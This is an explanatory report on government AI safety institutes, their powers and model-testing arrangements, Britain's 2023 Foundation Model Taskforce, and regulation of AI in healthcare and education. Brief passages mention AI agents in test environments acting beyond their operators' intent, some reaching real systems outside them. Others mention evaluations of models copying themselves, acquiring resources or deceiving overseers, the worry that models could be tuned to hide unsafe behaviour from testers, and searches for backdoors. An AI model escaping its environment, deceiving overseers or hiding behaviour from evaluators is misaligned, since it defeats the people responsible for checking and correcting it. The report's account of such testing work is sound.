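# Government taskforces and institutes for frontier AI safety: what they are for, what powers they have and how they test models with developers

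## What a government AI safety institute is

A government AI safety institute is a public body that mainly tests and studies the most capable artificial intelligence models. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and governments in North America, Europe and Asia set up their own over roughly the next fifteen months. Some are called centres, offices or associations instead, and the two best known have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. In most of them, the core job is to obtain a model, before its public release if possible, test whether it can do things that would endanger people, and report the findings to ministers, other agencies and the company that built it.

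Government AI safety institutes are small organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has over 100 technical staff, according to its website, including senior people who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Almost all of the institutes get access to models through voluntary agreements, which companies may decline. Very few have a statutory power to demand a model or stop its release.

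### The basic terms

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on very large and varied data and can be adapted to many tasks. The model behind a chatbot, for example, can draft a letter, summarise a contract and write a computer program. An older kind of AI system, such as a bank's fraud detector, does only the one task it was trained for.

A frontier model is a foundation model that is among the most capable in existence at a given time. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. UK AISI compared the hacking abilities of leading models in 2026 and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. An ability that only a few companies control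 in January may therefore be available to anyone by the summer, so a government has good reason to want to know about it in January.

Frontier AI has no agreed legal definition. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that introduced the term "covered frontier model" without defining it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order left federal agencies to define the term using classified tests of hacking ability.

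Developers are the companies that train frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. A hospital or bank that builds a service on somebody else's model is not a developer in this sense.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The simplest kind is a fixed set of questions with known answers, scored like a school exam. A more demanding kind gives the model software tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and leaves it to work alone for hours or days. Tests of this second kind can also show trends. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, told Parliament in September 2026 that, in UK AISI's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown a little over fivefold a year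 (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He also gave a warning about the method. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had all reported incidents in which AI agents in test or development environments did things their operators had not intended, and some reached real systems outside those environments.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. For example, developers train chatbots to refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and a separate filter may block the answer if the training fails.

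Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer releases the model to the public. After release, anyone can test a model by paying for access or, if it is open-weight, by downloading it. The US institute, for example, assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had published it in June 2026. Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release, or a version of it without its safeguards. Developers frequently supply versions without safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute. Testers want these versions because a refusal reveals very little about what the model can do. People do find ways around safeguards, so officials who are worried about weapons need to know what the model could help with once the safeguards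 are bypassed.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

At the start of 2023, a minister who wanted to know whether a new model could help somebody build a weapon had, in practice, to ask the company that made it. The company held the model, employed most of the people who understood it, ran the tests and decided which results to publish. It also had a product to sell. Even if developers were honest, officials could not tell a careful assessment from a careless one, and had none of their own to compare it with. Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which started work in 2023, was the first attempt to fix this by building expertise inside the state. UK AISI grew out of it.

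Narayan told Parliament that the institute had three purposes: to build a scientific understanding of the most advanced systems and their risks, to work with developers on security before release, and to ground government policy in "independent evidence". A month later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech at Imperial College London, he compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state had nobody capable of enforcing them. The inspectorate started with only four inspectors for thousands of mills, but it established that protecting people from a new technology takes institutions with expertise as well as laws.

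The comparison with factory inspectors is fair on expertise but not on power. The Factory Act of 1833 gave inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent, while UK AISI has no such right of access to a developer's model. Britain also had factory laws before it appointed inspectors to enforce them, whereas UK AISI is something like an inspectorate with no frontier AI law to enforce.

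Another argument for testers inside government is that some of the knowledge needed to judge a dangerous answer is secret, which would be true even if every company were candid. A developer can hire good biologists and security engineers, but it cannot easily learn what an intelligence agency knows about other states' weapons programmes and hacking methods. The American agreements therefore allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the US government take part and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. In Britain, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's authority on computer security.

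Government testing still requires trust, but it moves some of that trust from the company to the state. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" rather than verifiable evidence. The same objection would apply to an institute that announced its conclusions without releasing its evidence.

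### Four roles that are easy to confuse

Most AI safety institutes are not regulators or watchdogs, though news reports often describe them that way. Government bodies that work on AI can have four different jobs. A research body tests models and reports what it finds. A standards body writes the methods, so that laboratories measuring the same thing get comparable results, and companies usually adopt its standards by choice. A regulator can demand information or access by law, order a company to change something, and punish it for refusing. A promotion unit tries to get more people, firms and public services to use AI. For cars, the equivalents are the crash-test laboratory, the committee that writes the crash-test procedure, the authority that can order a recall, and the ministry that subsidises electric cars.

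Britain keeps these jobs mostly apart. UK AISI is a research body, and its website describes it as one. It has begun to move towards standards work, and Narayan said in October 2026 that it would take "a significant role" in shaping a common understanding of technical standards. Promotion is mainly the job of the AI Taskforce, which the government announced in July 2026 to drive its overall AI strategy and pursue AI's benefits for growth and public services. Its purpose is very different from that of the 2023 taskforce, despite the similar name. The government also promotes AI by investing in British AI firms. The largest recent example is the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which the business magazine Raconteur dates to April 2026. Testing and promotion are not completely separate, however. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records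 that in September 2026 the government made Leung both vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. No British body regulates frontier models as such.

In the United States, one body, CAISSI, does several of these jobs. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its functions include work on guidelines and voluntary standards, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assessments of foreign models, including a search for hidden backdoors. The centre is also meant to be industry's main point of contact in government, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries, and to help secure American dominance of international standards. CAISSI is therefore a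 research and standards body with some of the duties of a trade advocate, not a regulator. It is separate from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Force's task is to coordinate federal policy and dealings with industry.

The European AI Office is the only true regulator among the main bodies. It enforces the parts of the European Union's AI Act that cover general-purpose models (roughly, foundation models), and it also does evaluation and promotion work. The institutes in Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and India are research bodies, and some also write testing guidance. China's counterpart is a network of existing research organisations that also represents the country in international discussions of AI safety. Other agencies, chiefly the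 Cyberspace Administration of China, regulate AI there.

How a government divides up these jobs affects how useful its tests are. A research body cannot make anyone act on a finding, so a dangerous result leads to a repair only if the developer chooses to make one or some other authority steps in. Giving the tester the power to punish would fix that, but a company and its engineers would probably be less open with a tester that can fine the company. An office that combines testing with promotion has an interest in finding that the risks are low. Britain's arrangement favours openness from developers over the power to compel them, and the European one does roughly the opposite.

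### The main bodies and their names

Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri count ten other countries with organisations on the British model, often set up with British help (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The table covers the bodies that matter most for the history of frontier testing, plus the Indian and Chinese ones. Entries for Britain, the United States and the European Union are as of December 2026, while the others show names and parent bodies at founding.

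| Place | Body | Founded | Parent body | Can it compel access to a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute since February 2025 (UK AISI) | November 2023 | Cabinet Office | No |
| United States | US AI Safety Institute (US AISI); CAISI from June 2025; CAISSI since autumn 2026 | November 2023 (announced) | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Department of Commerce | No |
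| European Union | European AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | No |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | No |
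| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development | No |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | No |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | None; a network of research organisations | No |

The American names cause the most confusion because one body has had three. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the order's uneven results. That autumn,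 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In CAISSI documents, an "SI system" is a present-day AI system, whereas "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

Britain made a smaller change, keeping the initials AISI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that "AI Security Institute" better described what the team had always worked on.

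UK AISI began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government broke up in July 2026. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the official fact sheet on the reorganisation, assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office has since issued the September statement on the institute's work and announced Leung's appointment, so the transfer has evidently happened, although the institute's website still names the old department as its parent.

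A "no" in the last column applies to the institute, not necessarily to its government. Under the American executive order of June 2026, the government invites developers to let it examine a new model for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners, but it does not require a licence or clearance. The Congressional Research Service points out that a major developer may decline, but also notes that the Trump administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The US government can evidently act against a model, even though its testing centre has no power to do so.

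Japan may be the next country to move from voluntary AI safety measures to mandatory ones. Its current AI law only lets the state investigate, guide and advise, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). On 11 November 2026, a government working group discussed a draft that would require companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance to take safety measures, enforced through reports to the state, formal recommendations and orders that carry penalties. By the end of the month, a government strategy panel had outlined a bill to strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) reported. These new powers would not automatically go to Japan's AI Safety Institute, which could remain a research body alongside a separate regulator.

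## April to October 2023: Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce

Britain set up its first government body for frontier AI to build and adopt the technology, but within a few months had turned it into a body for testing AI. The government first mentioned a taskforce on foundation models in March 2023, in a review of its security and foreign policy, and gave it £100 million on 24 April. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge and asked him to build a safety research team. In September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in late October Sunak announced that its work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute.

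### The April announcement

In its press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the UK government set two main aims: "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models, and broad adoption of safe and reliable ones. Ministers did not define "sovereign", but Hogarth later gave peers an example of the concern behind it, recorded in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He said that a government that wants to run sensitive taxpayer data through a leading model must either send the data to a company such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, or control a system of its own.

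The other purposes supported those two. The taskforce was to make Britain globally competitive in the technology and a "global standard bearer for AI safety". It would work with industry to make models safe and reliable, and help steer about £900 million the government had already set aside for computing. The plan included safety from the start, but mostly as a means to adoption. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that safe and reliable systems would give the public and businesses the trust they needed to use AI.

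The £100 million was for "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", which was meant to create openings for British firms. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months, and named healthcare and education as promising fields. MacLellan and Ravikumar of Reuters described the taskforce as a body to help develop foundation models for such fields. The taskforce would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, would advise them on setting it up until they found a chair.

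The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised ministers, also argued for a national capability. It warned that without one the government risked a technology gap that would become harder to close. Among other things, the council wanted a place to test rigorously what foundation models could and could not do. An official later credited the council, which the government had by then disbanded, with helping to bring about the taskforce.

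### Seven weeks to a different purpose

In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the conversation began with AI's economic opportunities, and then Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about its risks. All three agreed to let the British government test their models before release.

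Sunak announced the deal on 12 June in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). He described the taskforce's £100 million as the largest sum that any government was devoting to AI safety, although ministers had announced the same money seven weeks earlier for infrastructure and procurement. He still promised that AI would improve public services, but as a separate strand of policy.

Six days later the government named Hogarth as chair. He had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual survey of AI since 2018. He had also invested in more than 50 AI companies, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023). In April he had argued in the *Financial Times* that the corporate race towards "God-like" AI could, at worst, destroy the human race. His appointment signalled to the industry that Sunak was now interested in such risks. Hogarth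 later told the Lords committee that he had been asked to report to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and to quickly build a research team that could help them work out the right guardrails.

The taskforce took its new name on 7 September. Ministers explained in a written statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the name acknowledged the taskforce's role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". The statement also kept the delivery of public sector uses among the taskforce's duties, so the original remit formally remained. The plan for sovereign capability made little visible progress. In November Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government had not yet decided whether a sovereign language model made sense.

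At the same hearing the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Camrose to admit that the government had shifted its emphasis to safety. "I do acknowledge that," he replied. He thought the tone, though not the content, of the government's March policy paper on AI had perhaps favoured innovation at the expense of safety, and he called the choice between the two a false dichotomy.

### The vaccine model, and what money could buy

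Ministers said from the beginning that they were copying the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. In 2020 that body, led by the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, signed contracts for several vaccines before anybody knew which would work, so that Britain would have doses as soon as one did. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, wrote that it had delegated authority to make decisions and investments faster than government normally can. The AI taskforce would operate with the "same agility and delegated authority", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

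The two taskforces were most alike in leadership and hiring. Hogarth, like Bingham, was an investor from outside the civil service with direct access to the prime minister, and he worked unpaid. Sunak also moved Ollie Ilott, a senior official in his own office, to the taskforce as its director. In an interview with the think tank CEPA, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute that followed, credited its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent.

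The taskforce had limited freedom over its spending. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), it was functionally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's most senior civil servant was accountable for the taskforce's spending, and the Treasury applied its usual controls. Much of the taskforce's speed probably came from the prime minister's backing.

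The vaccine analogy is weakest on bargaining power. A vaccine maker wants to sell doses, so a government placing a large order has influence over it. The April plan fitted this fairly well, because a state that buys AI for its public services is also a customer. But a safety team mainly wants knowledge of other firms' products, including those not yet for sale, and the developers had little need of the taskforce's money. Hogarth told TIME that companies were spending $100 million on a single training run, which was most of his budget. OpenAI had raised $300 million in its latest funding round, and Google had spent $39.5 billion on research and development in 2022.

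The taskforce could buy researchers' time, help from specialist organisations and access to computers. Hogarth argued that this was enough for useful work, since safety research is "much less capital-intensive" than training a model. He was probably right about the cost, but the main obstacle was access to unreleased models, which the taskforce could not buy.

The Vaccine Taskforce also worked alongside a medicines regulator that could refuse to authorise a vaccine. Manufacturers had to show the regulator their trial data to sell in Britain. No British authority had comparable power over AI developers in 2023.

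### What the developers had promised

The three companies had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models "for research and safety purposes". A week after Sunak's speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what they would share. TIME later reported that officials did not know either, because they had negotiated the wording with the companies but none of the technical details.

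The largest open question was whether the companies would hand over their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own machines, alter it and study its inner workings. A tester who connects to a model on the company's servers can only send questions and read the answers, and the company may be able to watch. The government asked for the weights, but the companies refused outright because the weights were their most valuable property and they feared that other governments would demand the same. Officials found that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

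Companies could still watch the tests, and some researchers worried that a developer who knew the questions could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. In the eventual compromise, the companies agreed not to log the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Instead, testers would use stand-ins, such as asking about a harmless virus to learn whether a model could help with a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, argued that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could also do so on the dangerous one. The compromise still limited one advantage of testing inside government, because officials could use secret knowledge to choose questions and judge answers but could not include it in what they typed.

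Official descriptions of the promise changed over the summer and autumn. In September Hogarth wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access", although he declined to tell TIME what kind of access, if any, the government had secured. On 30 October, twenty weeks after Sunak's speech, the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023) said the taskforce was still working with the companies "to secure" access.

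### Researchers, partners and computers

Hogarth published two progress reports, which he compared to a start-up's updates to its investors. They describe how the taskforce grew.

| | June 2023 | 7 September 2023 | 30 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined experience of the research team in frontier AI | 3 years (one person) | Over 50 years | 150 years |
| Partner organisations | – | 4 in the first group | 11 |
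| Computing | – | Through 10 Downing Street's data science team | Isambard-AI supercomputer planned in Bristol |

In June the taskforce had one researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join the department. Hogarth told the Lords that by mid-September he had ten people with real frontier expertise. Recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety research groups. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director. In October Jade Leung joined from OpenAI, where she had worked on the governance of advanced AI.

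In his September interview, Hogarth said that neither pay nor competition from large technology companies had been a barrier to hiring. But he also told peers that the people he wanted could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector, and in October he described persuading leading researchers to join the government as the taskforce's hardest challenge.

Total years of experience is an odd way to measure a testing body, because it counts what went into the taskforce rather than what it produced, whereas the Vaccine Taskforce could count doses. The figure does show that the state had begun to hire people who understood the technology, as Hogarth had set out to do. Neither progress report contains a test result for any model. Hogarth held the first results back for the November summit at Bletchley Park, where his team planned ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss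 of human control and unpredictable progress.

Outside organisations supplied skills the taskforce did not yet have. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on hacking risks. Apollo Research studied whether models might deceive the people overseeing them. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to develop tests for social effects. OpenMined worked on software to help governments and research organisations do safety research together.

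Hogarth wanted his researchers to have the same tools as their counterparts at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, but most of the computing power was still only promised. In September they were getting computing power through a team in Downing Street. The larger machine, Isambard-AI, would have thousands of advanced chips but had not yet been built. It would belong to a national AI research facility, which the taskforce had helped to establish, rather than to the taskforce alone.

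### Legal powers

The taskforce had no statutory powers. It could hire, sign contracts and spend money, as any part of a department can, but it could not require a company to provide a model, answer questions or delay a release. The "delegated authority" in the June announcement covered decisions inside government and gave Hogarth no authority over developers.

Donelan defended this on grounds of speed. In December 2023 she told MPs that a British law takes about a year to pass on average, while the next set of models would arrive within six months. She expected every country to legislate eventually but wanted to understand the risks first, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). She also told the MPs that the government planned no AI bill in that parliamentary session. Her timing argument is reasonable for the autumn of 2023,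 but it is weaker as a reason not to start legislating, since a bill introduced then could have been law by the end of 2024.

### Criticism of the narrower remit

Baroness Harding challenged the new direction when Hogarth appeared before the Lords committee on 12 September. She pointed out that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civic society. Its seven members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and two other national security officials. She feared that he was building a "single-discipline" taskforce, and doubted that AI researchers alone could design guardrails. She also asked whether he had given up on AI's opportunities.

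"No, not at all," Hogarth answered. "It is a sequencing challenge." He said that experts were warning about hacking and biological weapons, that the possible harm was large, and that a team that tried to do everything at once would achieve nothing. He asked for patience, as he had been in the job only 11 weeks, and mentioned that board member Helen Stokes-Lampard was a practising family doctor. In October the taskforce brought in Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in testing AI for social harms, which partly addressed Harding's complaint. The Bishop of Leeds asked in November whether the new institute employed ethicists, but Camrose did not know.

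The government also replied that a different team handled the wider harms. The department had set up a central AI risk function to monitor all AI risks, including those from systems already in everyday use. Peers already knew that the institute had a budget of hundreds of millions of pounds, but when Harding asked in November about the risk function's budget, the official in charge of AI regulation could not give a figure.

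Two witnesses who appeared with Hogarth in September had different objections. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, said he was "a little annoyed" to hear that the government lacked expertise, since he had advised it for seven years. He questioned why national security work was not based in the Ministry of Defence, and thought £100 million was small compared with the roughly £7 billion that Britain's main research funder spends each year. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes open models, welcomed the taskforce but wanted support for firms across the economy as well as attention to a few companies around San Francisco. He noted that France had just put €40 million into open-source development.

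Others wanted Hogarth to go further. Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI safety, urged the taskforce to act as the top authority on AI risk, commit publicly to targets, and help other countries set up their own taskforces.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee sided with the critics in its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee concluded that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and wanted it to rebalance towards opportunities and near-term risks, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The Scottish magazine Holyrood reported that peers thought catastrophe unlikely within three years and worried about the neglect of copyright and reliability. Hogarth had a fair answer on timing, which was that a government will have started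 too late if it waits to hire testers until a model can help with a serious cyberattack. But his argument for sequencing depended on somebody eventually returning to the aims he had postponed.

### Conflicts of interest

Hogarth owned shares in companies that his taskforce would study, including Anthropic, one of the three that had promised access. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four investments directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Stability AI and Lakera, an AI security company. He sold all of these holdings except Stability AI, from which he arranged to receive no personal gain. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI firm that became a taskforce partner, although the department considered that investment outside the taskforce's scope.

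The department fixed the sale prices at their June 2023 level so that he could not profit from anything that happened after he became chair. He agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share what he learned in government with his outside businesses. He remained a partner at Plural but withdrew from its decisions on investments within the taskforce's scope.

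These terms are fairly strict for an unpaid post, and Hogarth told peers that the sales had been "reasonably expensive" for him. Baroness Stowell accepted that anybody with the right experience would have conflicts of interest, but she pressed for the details to be made public for Hogarth's own protection, and he agreed. At that point the government had published only a short note on the arrangements.

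The rules for his advisers were less visible. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the campaigning journalists of The Citizens, appeared on the same day as the second progress report. It traced links between the taskforce's advisers, the AI industry and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much research on catastrophic AI risk. For example, the investment company Clifford co-founded had raised money from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and the department did not respond when the journalists asked whether he still had a financial interest in the company.

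The investigation found connections but did not show that they had distorted any decisions. In 2023, most people who understood frontier models had worked for a developer or taken money from a funder with views on the subject. Still, one overlap was clear from the taskforce's own first report. Christiano had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing arm, ARC Evals, was among the taskforce's first partners. The taskforce promised in the report that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflicts policy. The journalists asked what that meant in practice and got no reply. The Lords later recommended that the government publish the conflict-of-interest safeguards whenever it brings a private sector expert into policymaking, and check after six months that the expert has followed them.

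## Healthcare and education: what became of the taskforce's sector work

The taskforce reported no pilot in any hospital or school. When ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, they left the search for new public uses of AI with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) rather than giving it to the institute. Health and education bodies have since done most of the work in their sectors. The medicines regulator and the NHS control which medical AI products reach patients, and the Department for Education publishes safety standards for AI products that schools buy. The institute studies some of the same harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but does not approve products.

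### What happened to the promises of 2023

Ministers wrote in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* that foundation models could speed up diagnosis and drug discovery, and free teachers from routine work to concentrate on teaching. The six months ministers allowed for the first pilots ended on 24 October 2023.

The Frontier AI Taskforce's clearest link to healthcare or education was Helen Stokes-Lampard, a member of its advisory board. The taskforce wanted her partly because, as a family doctor, she could observe how conversational AI affected everyday diagnosis. The board had no teacher. Hogarth's second progress report, published six days after the deadline for the first pilots, does not mention any pilots.

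Three days later the government published DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which divided the taskforce's work. The institute took the safety research and evaluations, while DSIT kept "identifying new uses for AI in the public sector" and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, also wrote to Baroness Stowell, whose committee had pressed ministers about their shift towards safety. Donelan's letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), described the institute at length but did not mention hospitals, schools or public services, though she attached the policy paper.

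DSIT did little with its half of the work. When asked in Parliament how the department was identifying new uses for AI, the minister Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed projects that included £100 million for AI in the life sciences and up to £2 million for teachers' tools. An MP then asked for a table of every new use the department had found. DSIT replied, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that each public body looked for its own uses and that DSIT did not "identify and track these". It gave this answer less than three weeks after publishing the paper that assigned it the task. DSIT had also not deployed any AI tools itself.

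Separating model testing from the sector work was sensible, because researchers hired to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack have no particular skill in running a hospital pilot. But the testers got a permanent institute with a chair and a promised budget, while the sector work became one of many policy functions, and later governments had to build it up again.

The money for healthcare came separately. In the week that Sunak announced the institute, he also announced the AI Life Sciences Accelerator Mission. According to the UK government's *New £100 million fund to capitalise on AI’s game-changing potential*, it would explore how AI could help with conditions such as cancer and dementia. This fund took up the promise about drug discovery, which raises fewer new regulatory questions than diagnosis, where AI takes part in a patient's care and is harder to judge. A regulator judges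 a new medicine mainly on its trial results, whether a chemist or a model first proposed the molecule.

### How an AI product reaches NHS patients

The UK government's AI Exemplars programme, a set of pilots in public services, includes three health projects. One forecasts how busy accident and emergency departments will be, and another helps clinicians identify conditions such as lung cancer. The third, ambient voice technology, uses a language model to draft notes and the patient's letter from the audio of a consultation, for the clinician to check.

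The supplier starts by writing down what the tool is for, because British law treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on these tools, plain transcription usually falls outside the definition, while generative summaries of a consultation probably fall inside it.

The intended purpose also helps to determine the product's risk class. The maker of a low-risk device can declare that it meets the legal requirements and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). For a higher-risk device, an independent organisation called an approved body must first examine the maker's evidence. Unlike UK AISI, the MHRA does not normally test the product itself, but it does have legal powers over the company.

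The NHS then applies its own standard assessment, which covers clinical safety, data protection, cyber security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use. The supplier must also keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the tool could hurt a patient, how likely and how serious each one is, and what reduces the risk. For a note-taking tool, one hazard is that the model drops the word "not" from "not allergic to penicillin". The hospital then assesses the tool's safety in its own clinics, because the same software is more dangerous where rushed doctors sign drafts without reading them. Once the tool is in use, the maker must report serious incidents to the MHRA.

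These rules suit foundation models poorly because Parliament and the regulator designed them for devices that stay the same after approval. *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, draws this as its core criticism from 761 responses to an official call for evidence. A language model can give different answers to the same question. If its developer replaces it with a new version, the supplier's evidence describes a product that patients no longer use.

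The intended-purpose rule leaves another gap. A general chatbot is not normally a medical device if its developer does not offer it for medical use, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

### The AI Airlock and the 2026 reforms

The MHRA has studied some of these problems through the AI Airlock, a programme it started in 2024. The regulator, the NHS and a few companies examine real products under supervision and work out what evidence the rules should require. The MHRA chose five technologies for the pilot. One, from Philips, used a language model to help draft the summary of a radiology report. Another, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, answered clinicians' questions from national clinical guidelines. Companies that take part must still get approval through the ordinary process before they can sell their products.

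In September 2025 the MHRA also set up an independent National Commission, chaired by the NHS consultant Alastair Denniston, to advise on new rules. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations a year later. The main ones appear in the UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026):

- The MHRA should authorise new AI models in stages, as learner drivers start with L-plates. A model would first work under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation by performing safely with real patients.
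- Monitoring should continue for as long as a product is in use.
- Patients should be able to look up safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents.
- The MHRA should have stronger powers of enforcement.

Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who had criticised the taskforce in 2023, chaired the commission's technology group. He argued that regulators cannot rely on a single approval, because generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances and change after release. The same argument applies to frontier testing, because an institute that examines a model for a few weeks before release sees only one version, in conditions the testers chose.

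The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026), but has so far set out only initial steps for most of them. On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for a third phase of the Airlock, which will focus on monitoring products already in use (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026).

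It is uncertain whether the NHS can do the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that supplied much of the commission's research, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said that a product's performance can change in routine use. He has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but his observation is plausible because patients, staff habits and software all change.

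### What schools ask of a supplier

The first education funding went to tools for teachers, as ministers had promised. The Department for Education gave its grant of up to £2 million to Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes free lesson materials. One of the later Exemplars supplied content that companies could use to build time-saving tools for educators.

By 2026 the government also wanted AI to teach pupils directly. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) describes a move from many separate pilots to a few large projects, and mentions plans for a national AI tutoring programme. Using AI for tutoring is riskier than using it for lesson planning, because pupils see its mistakes before a teacher can correct them.

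The Department for Education published product safety standards for generative AI in January 2025 and extended them in January 2026. Schools can use them to question a supplier before buying, but no regulator licenses AI tutors in the way that device law controls medical software.

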